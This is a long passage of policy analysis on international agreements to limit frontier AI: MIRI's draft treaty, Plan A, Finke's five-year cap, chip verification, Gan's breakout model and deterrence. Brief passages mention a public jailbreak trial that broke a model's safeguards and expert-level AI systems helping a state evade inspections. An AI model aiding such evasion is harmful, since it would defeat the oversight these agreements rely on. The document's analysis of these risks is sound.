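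The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person produced it. Courts have not resolved whether that rule is compatible with the First Amendment. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have led to a Supreme Court ruling on the question, but the government dropped the case.

### The MIRI draft: who decides and who can leave

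An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members, though it could admit others. The council would need consensus to act, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. That body's director-general could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the treaty by itself, while other members of the agreement could only make recommendations.

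The authors say that this reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other governments would still find it hard to accept. For example, a Chinese inspector could block a medium-sized training run at a French university under rules that France had no vote on.

Yet the agreement needs France and every other country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American-Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under the draft agreement, countries that didn't join would have little legal access to AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes.

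The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. But it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before leaving.

### Objections to the MIRI draft

The authors acknowledge that major governments lack the political will for this. They propose to build up in stages, and they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Their evidence on expert opinion supports them only in part. In a 2023 survey, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Even a leader who accepted the 10% figure would have to believe that a halt would reduce the risk before agreeing to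 one.

The paper proposes a research ban even though it calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". Its reasons are that methods improve threefold each year and could also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. These numbers are good evidence that a limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, but they don't show that governments can stop ideas from spreading. The paper counts only about 5,000 researchers at the top companies, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and one of them could also find the next big improvement.

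Governments could abuse a system that registers chips and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but the draft asks everyone else to accept surveillance that is certain and immediate as protection against a danger they consider remote.

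The authors argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and controls on training are no longer enough once a model is dangerous merely to run. This problem may already affect their own draft, which they wrote when existing models did not seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement is already speeding up progress, an agreement signed today would also have to control what companies do with the models they already have. The authors expect that to be more invasive, and say that at some point it might become impossible.

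They also reject the idea that AI could shorten the halt by doing the safety research itself, arguing that early systems might not be capable or trustworthy enough. *AI 2040: Plan A* instead bets that AI can do this research.

### Plan A: a rising ceiling and a pause

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its message is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The plan is written as a year-by-year story. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments step in and delay it by ten years.

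In the story, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the team's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Its author wrote parts of the plan but speaks only for himself. Companies keep training AI under a shared ceiling on its capabilities, which both countries raise together and at the same rate. Other states join later, with little real say, in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

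This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors expect otherwise. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, notes that only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan lets production of computing power and robots grow by at most a factor of four each year, which would allow the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, that many chips could in theory take a fifth of a second to complete the largest training run the draft permits.

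In 2035 the two countries pause AI development, when AI is at the level of top human experts. Companies keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use huge numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably have the goals people intend. The MIRI draft is meant to stop development before anyone builds such systems.

The two proposals also differ on research, which the MIRI draft would ban and Plan A would have companies publish. Companies have less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves, and publication lets outsiders see what is dangerous. Critics worry that a published shortcut would also help anyone with hidden chips.

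The restart in 2040 depends on confidence that the experts' successors will be safe. Astral Codex Ten treats the date as a convenience of the story and would accept waiting until 2100 if the trusted AI systems advised it. By then, governments would have let those systems control nuclear weapons so that no human could launch them in a coup. This would cross one of the Global Call's example red lines.

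Astral Codex Ten argues against a longer pause mainly because the deal might fall apart. It also warns that a government running a secret project on a hidden 1.5% of the chips might achieve a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, it says, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous model on equipment that an ordinary university can afford.

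### Objections to Plan A

The caps on production would be hard to negotiate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, identifies no obvious way to divide them between the two countries. It argues that a per-capita limit on robots would reduce China's lead over the United States, and that the United States would object to caps based on how many each country has when it signs.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* focuses on what happens if a state breaks the agreement. With so many chips and expert-level AI systems already in place, that state might complete an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement, within days. The other side would have to detect the violation and destroy the state's data centres before then. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also help the state look for ways to evade inspections, so Forethought proposes safeguards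 that would prevent AI systems everywhere from giving such help.

The MIRI draft carries less risk on this point because it never allows such systems to exist. Plan A's defenders answer the fear of small secret projects better than the fear of open defection. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to use the legal expert-level AI undetected. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

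### How a limit could end

Every limit needs some way to end, if only because AI would be worth having if people could develop it safely. The MIRI draft mentions several possible conditions, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, but leaves the details open. Finke's July 2026 paper addresses those details. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation, and that no member has the technical means to switch off another's chips.

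Finke calls anything that raises the cap a relaxation condition, and also a termination condition if it ends the agreement. A good condition should be accurate, meaning it is met only when the risk has fallen. Governments should also be able to tell whether it has been met, keep enough freedom to change their minds, and have some successful precedent. The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
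|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the text; all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
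| A new body specifies the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and a few look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy, but also calls it weak evidence that relaxing the limit would be safe. A period without incidents under strict limits is a poor guide to what would happen without them, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

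An agreement could require progress in safety. This criterion rates highest for accuracy, but nobody agrees on how to measure it. A panel of experts might judge whether progress is sufficient, although governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently. Alternatively, the agreement could require a model that resists every attempt to extract harmful answers. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a way to defeat the safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the trial to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

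None of the older treaties in Finke's survey states what success would look like. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. Finke considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest to an AI agreement. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their capacity to launch nuclear weapons. It ran for 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension. Either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in danger.

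New START, signed in 2010, shortened the term to ten years and the notice required for withdrawal to three months. The United States and Russia extended it for five years shortly before it was due to expire. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and accused the United States of violating it, and the treaty has since expired. Supporters of Plan A take this as a warning against long pauses. It also shows that two hostile powers can keep renewing limits for decades if both still want them.

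Finke borrows START's fixed term, short extension and withdrawal clause. The AI agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The restrictions would come first and the details of the exit later, the reverse of the order in the ozone treaties. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

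A member could leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice for the opposite purpose, to give the other members time to remove the departing country's chips.

The proposals also differ in what happens when the United States and China disagree. Under the MIRI draft, either country could keep the limits in place by refusing to lift them. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. That makes the plan easier to sign, but it offers the least protection against whichever government is most eager to race ahead on AI.

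| Proposal | What it limits | Who must join | What triggers the duty | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Release of untested models | The United States and China at first | A company is ready to release a model | As long as members find it useful | Members stop taking part |
| Red lines | Named uses and behaviours | Ideally every state | Someone plans or detects a forbidden use or behaviour | Permanently | No planned end |
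| CIGI framework convention | Nothing specific until states add protocols | As many states as possible; protocols can start with fewer | A state ratifies a protocol | Each protocol sets its own term | Each protocol sets its own exit |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | The United States and China first, then all states | A run exceeds 10²² FLOP or a cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | No end date, possibly decades | The council lifts the limits, or a member leaves without its chips |
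| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | AI capability, and growth in chips and robots | The United States and China, others later | AI reaches the shared ceiling | From 2029 to about 2040, with a pause from 2035 | Governments trust that more capable AI will be safe |
| Five-year cap (Finke) | Training above an agreed amount of computation | NATO countries and China | A run exceeds the cap | Five years, plus two if members agree | Members accept conditions for relaxing it, or it lapses; a member may leave with four months' notice |

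## How compliance could be checked and enforced

Every proposed limit on AI training assumes that a government could check whether its rival was complying. Some methods for doing so, such as checking customs records, are long established, while others depend on monitoring devices that nobody has built yet. Governments would also need a way to respond to a violation before the violator gained too much from it.

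### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with what a country declares. Inspectors would check that a company's models came from the code, data and computation it reported, and that they meet the agreement's requirements, such as passing a test for whether they help people build weapons. Inspectors would then look for undeclared activity, which could be extra work in a known data centre or an entire unreported one.

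Inspectors would mostly track chips. They would count new chips at the factory, trace each sale, match the chips to declared data centres and find out what the data centres use them for. Companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one, so inspectors couldn't tell from a count alone whether anyone was breaking a limit on training. If the agreement also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would, inspectors would need to know what leading researchers were working on.

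A shared test before release needs much less. Inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the company released the same model it had tested.

Even perfect checks would prove only that a country had followed the rules. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce the danger as a separate problem that researchers haven't solved.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used in the best AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that governments could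 stop production at any plant they couldn't monitor. It assesses only technical feasibility, not whether the governments and companies involved would agree.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. The catalogue relies on public sources, so governments that can demand records should be able to locate many more.

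Satellite images can reveal large data centres because these need unusual amounts of cooling equipment. In one test, an automated search found every data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this threshold comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

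Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the limit for training runs. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that draft allows. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same chips more than three years. Governments could therefore rely much more on satellites to enforce a high limit than a low one. To find the clusters of 16 chips that the MIRI draft covers, they would need sales records, informants and honest declarations.

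In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine what the United States could do within about a year to check that exported chips stay where they should. They rate export documents as weak evidence because people can forge them. They consider on-site inspections highly effective but too expensive to use everywhere, and live video inspections cheaper but less reliable.

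They also rate two untried methods as highly effective. In one, the government would pick a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. In the other, a trusted server would send a message to a chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. This method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network.

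None of these methods is enough by itself. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, once concentrated on inspecting declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now also considers everything else it knows about a country's nuclear abilities. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar mix for chips, with cheap, continuous checks that trigger an inspection when something looks wrong.

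### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector in a data centre can count chips but can't see what they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out, but all three still need substantial research before a government could rely on them against a determined rival.

Chips could securely record the computations they run, which could eventually give the most precise evidence. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features. But both countries would have to trust the company that designed the chip. Beijing might not accept an American chip's record of activity in a Chinese data centre, and Washington might not accept a record from a Chinese chip.

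Devices outside the chips could avoid some of that problem, because both countries could examine the devices before installing them. One kind would record the data that chips send one another and compare it with the work the company declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world instead of every chip or server. This method would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips were used for, which they would still have to analyse.

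Inspectors could also combine power meters with partial repetition of the work. They would rerun a sample of the declared training on secure chips to see whether it gave the same result. They would then check whether all the declared work added up to what the data centre could have done. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at the speed in the MIRI draft would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company declared only 2 × 10²⁵, inspectors would want it to account for the other 6 × 10²⁴, which is six times the draft's limit for one training run. To rule out a gap as large as 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to measure the total to within about 4%.

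Until these methods work, governments could station inspectors permanently in data centres. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner could switch those chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would be reliable, but people would lose AI services that the limits weren't meant to affect.

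*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception.

### Asking the people involved

Frontier AI projects employ many people, and a secret project would have to keep them all quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year. International inspectors would interview staff privately in neutral places. Whistleblowers would have reporting channels that even intense state surveillance couldn't detect, and might be guaranteed asylum.

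These methods are also among the few ways to check limits on research, since researchers can develop better training methods without many chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. There are few enough of them that other governments might notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. But he warns that a state could refuse access to its classified research, and that monitoring researchers would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

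It is hard to estimate how well any of this would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A software engineer in California and one in Beijing would also face very different consequences for speaking to a foreign inspector.

The table summarises how ready each method is.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
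| Sales and shipping records | Who bought chips and where they went | In use, but weak alone |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use; unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | Ready, but expensive |
| Live video inspection | Which chips are present, with less certainty | Ready in simple forms |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a running chip is | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a version |
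| Security features in chips | What each chip is computing | Basic features are common; the rest is research |
| Network devices, power meters and repeated training | Whether the declared work is complete and accurate | Research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Possible within a year; effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use; hard for others to confirm |

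### Openness and military secrets

Governments might still be unwilling to use better methods. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so often pay for an arms race when they could agree to the same balance of power at a lower cost. Their answer is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. If inspectors need to see more than a country can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would benefit from one.

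Compliance would be hard to check at military data centres. An inspector would need to know how many chips a site has and whether it is using them to train a forbidden model. The armed forces would want to conceal much of this information, because it could reveal how they choose targets, what intelligence they collect and how much computing power they would have in a war.

A government could try to exempt its military sites, but the exemption would have to be tiny if the training limit were low. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a site with more than about 32 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and 32 chips are of little use to a major army. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a site could have about 32,000 chips. A higher limit would let governments keep much more secret, but it would also allow more capable and possibly more dangerous models. If a country had several exempt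 sites, they would have to share one allowance, because the country might combine their work.

Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, even though they deeply distrusted each other. For AI, satellite images, power supplies and sales records could provide some evidence about a military site without inspectors going inside, but they would not show what the chips were computing. A monitoring device that revealed only whether the work was allowed would help most. It would have to be secure enough for two rival armies to trust it, and such devices are still at the research stage.

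Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states need more monitoring when they can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. How deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy also matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives biotechnology as an example that is difficult to monitor, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the rest of the building may contain many commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent system of inspections, partly for ordinary political reasons. AI presents some of the same problem, because although a large data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, its work is just as hard to identify from outside.

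Besides secrecy, governments' unwillingness to make a deal can be an obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone needs to work out how to enforce it. That willingness can change. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to New Books Network's interview page for it, finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The monitoring technology available at that time could then determine how ambitious an agreement can be.

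### How long a pause could last

Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One leads and the other is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes (a "breakout"), the response window is the time the leader has to discover it and respond before the follower catches up.

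At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. As a simplified example, suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 from the leader's ideas and 2 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes. When it is 30 points behind, it gains only 6 points a month, 4 from the leader's ideas and 2 from its own research. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months.

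The window then shrinks even if both countries keep their promise. Gan assumes that each keeps buying chips during the pause, doubling its compute every six months. A follower that broke the agreement later would have more chips for the same task. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

To see whether the follower would be tempted to cheat, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks the agreement successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race but would gain most by cheating.

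If the leader discovers the breakout in time, it resumes development too, and both countries end up in the race worth 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of discovery within the window. Cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Complying is worth 2.5, so the follower does at least as well by complying if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

A shorter window makes a 32% chance of discovering a breakout harder to reach. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32% when *mw* is about 0.383, so *m* must be about 0.032 for a 12-month window and twice that for a 6-month window.

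Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times *m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need a response window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The window falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would more than cancel the gain from cooperation.

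| Cost of monitoring | Most monitoring each country would accept (*m*) | Shortest workable window | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the basic cost | 0.111 | 3.4 months | At least to month 31.8 |
| Basic cost | 0.056 | 6.9 months | To month 18.9 |
| Twice the basic cost | 0.028 | 13.8 months | It cannot begin |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can afford only half as much of it and would need a window of 13.8 months, but the window is only 12 months on the first day. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds at least until month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the pause has only 4.2 months left, and the leader will restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it.

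These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and to control over AI, and takes several other figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The dates are also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the leader needs a month to restart, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 14.8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and cooperation never begins at the basic cost. If both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts to month 25.5.

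The model counts the money spent on monitoring but not the loss of secrets through it, which is Coe and Vaynman's concern. The 32% standard is also low, since a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time and the follower refrains only because the gamble isn't worth it. A government that wanted to be confident of catching a violation would have to pay for far more monitoring.

As long as both countries keep adding chips during a pause, the time each has to respond to cheating shrinks. This conclusion depends less on the exact numbers. Plan A would pause AI for five years and let production of computing power quadruple each year, about the growth Gan assumes for each country's compute. A tighter limit on chips during the pause would make the response time shrink more slowly.

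### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, identifies 15 ways that limits on AI could become impossible before any agreement exists. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each one would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | None | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new ones | People get round the monitoring of chips |
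| Training limits stop working | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less training | Companies can train across many small sites; limits on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models exist | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an AI system that can spread by itself gets loose | None | None |
| Limits become politically unrealistic | None | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

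The five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies of the weights during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

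Better algorithms would do similar damage more gradually. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A hundredfold fall would take a little over four years at the lower rate, which the MIRI draft assumes, and less than 14 months at the higher one. With a range this wide, governments can't know how long a limit on computation would remain useful.

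Political obstacles are mostly easier to undo. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, as the Soviet Union eventually did. To keep limits possible, Barnett therefore recommends that governments start by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, paying for research on monitoring and exchanging information with rivals. He says these steps would cost relatively little and would not halt AI development.

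Not everyone would consider these measures a small burden. He would restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to locate, but it would also make small companies more dependent on some of their biggest competitors. His reason for acting early is that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. Someone could give that reason at any time, so it doesn't show how close the danger is or how much governments should sacrifice to avoid it.

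### Responding to a violation

Inspectors will rarely find perfect proof, so an agreement has to define what counts as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule from nuclear inspections that lets other countries presume a government is breaking the agreement if it refuses to cooperate. They also want several parties to approve any penalty, because a system that can shut down a rival's data centres would be a powerful weapon.

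The simplest penalty is reciprocity, meaning that if one country resumes development, so does the other. It needs no court or world police, but it deters only if the other country would carry out the threat. In Gan's main example it would, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Gan also tries a more dangerous version, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The country that is ahead would then rather fall behind than race, so its threat isn't believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the country that is behind. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. Countries that agree to a pause because they are terrified of a race may therefore need another penalty.

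They could refuse to sell chips to the violator. This would be a serious threat to most countries, which depend on the same few suppliers. It would do less against the United States or China in the short term, because a country planning a breakout could catch up in eight months with the chips it already has. Economic sanctions and visa bans, which the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes, have the same weakness against a fast breakout. They are better suited to persuading a reluctant country to join or to allow inspections.

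Rewards could also encourage compliance. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that left the agreement would lose both, which would act as a penalty.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003, in work that Gan cites, that environmental treaties succeed when they are self-enforcing. No higher authority can force countries to join or comply, so the terms must make both worthwhile for each country, given what the others do. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join.

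An AI agreement could treat chips in much the same way. A small country might clearly benefit from joining, since it would gain access to chips and AI services and give up a frontier project that it probably couldn't afford anyway. The United States and China need such rewards less. Each could gain mainly the other's restraint, so the agreement would be self-enforcing only while both valued that restraint more than a lead and trusted the monitoring.

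Some people would rely on a threat of force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, physical attacks on its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, and it has the advantage of not requiring rivals to sign a treaty or let inspectors in.

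They would still need to discover the project through intelligence alone, and to attack before the state finished training a dangerous model and copied it elsewhere. Those conditions push governments to act early on uncertain evidence, which between nuclear powers could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Gan also cites a warning by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. If a dangerous project came to need fewer chips, for instance, its rivals would have more trouble finding or destroying it.

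Leaders might also be unwilling to order an attack, and their rivals might suspect this. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be worried enough to act against a violator. That is plausible for the leaders who sign an agreement, but a limit meant to last for years would also depend on their successors, who may not share their fears.

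## What political leaders contribute to international agreements

An agreement to restrain AI would depend on the leaders who sign it and on their successors. It is hard to judge how much it would depend on them as individuals, because a leader who signs a treaty usually also leads a powerful country and has a large staff and favourable circumstances, any of which may explain why the treaty was reached.

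### Three kinds of leadership

*Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) examines how leaders help states agree on new international rules. Young, a political scientist, defines leadership as what individuals do to overcome the problems that keep states from reaching a deal they would all gain from, and he distinguishes three kinds of leadership.

Structural leaders turn their country's power into bargaining leverage, for example by offering or withholding computer chips the other side needs. Entrepreneurial leaders frame the issues, work out terms everyone could accept and broker the deal. They don't need to represent a powerful state, or any state. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas that shape how negotiators understand a problem and its possible solutions, often years before the talks begin.

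Young thinks much of the progress toward an international agreement comes from interaction between different kinds of leaders. He leaves out charisma because he sees no evidence that it matters much in this sort of bargaining. On his account, a friendship between two presidents would help only if it led one of them to offer or accept different terms.

Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that some cooperation needs no leader. Young replies that this work concerns spontaneous behaviour, while states that want a treaty have to bargain over its terms. The United States and China might each hold back out of fear of the other's response, but they would have to negotiate a schedule of data-centre inspections.

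A leader's personal contribution is distinct from the powers of the office and the country. The United States could license or block exports of Nvidia's best chips whoever was president, and any president would have considerable authority over those licences. But two presidents might disagree about whether to trade a licence for inspections in Chinese data centres. To show that one of them mattered personally, a historian would need reason to think that another person in the same office at the same time would have chosen differently.

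### Whether individuals change outcomes

Economists have tried to use data on growth to test whether individual leaders matter. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader would be misleading, because a bad economy can bring down a government. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office.

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since the same unrest might cause both an assassination and a change in economic growth. The other 77 leaders died of natural causes or in accidents, and Jones and Olken had good enough data to study 57 of them. For each, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

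Growth varies from year to year, so the test is whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. Let σ² be the ordinary variance of annual growth. By chance alone, the difference between average growth in the five years before a death and the five years after has a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders matter and each leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, a change of leader adds 2θ² to that variance, where θ is the change in annual growth from having a leader who is one standard deviation better. The total variance is then 1 + 5θ²/σ² times the variance from chance alone.

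Jones and Olken measured a ratio of 1.312. With σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is √(0.312 × 36/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This is a large effect. A country growing at 2% a year under an average leader would grow at 3.5% under a leader one standard deviation better. A result this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time on their main test and 2% on another.

The effect was 2.1 percentage points among 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Chinese growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Autocrats seemed to matter most in countries without political parties, though that comparison involves only nine leaders without parties and fifteen with them. This might suggest that the Communist Party limits what a Chinese leader can change, but Mao also led the Communist Party.

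Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a test that doesn't rely on deaths. They measured how well the real sequence of leaders explained each country's growth, then shuffled the order many times while keeping each leader's time in office the same length. The real order explained growth better than chance would predict, again more so in autocracies. They also found that American state governors influence public finances and crime but not overall prosperity, so leaders may have more influence over what they control directly.

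Easterly and Pennings (2020) dispute the difference between autocrats and democrats. In *Leader Value Added*, they estimated how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish only a few leaders' contributions from chance, and autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among those few. Leaders may therefore matter on average, even though researchers can rarely say with confidence which ones did.

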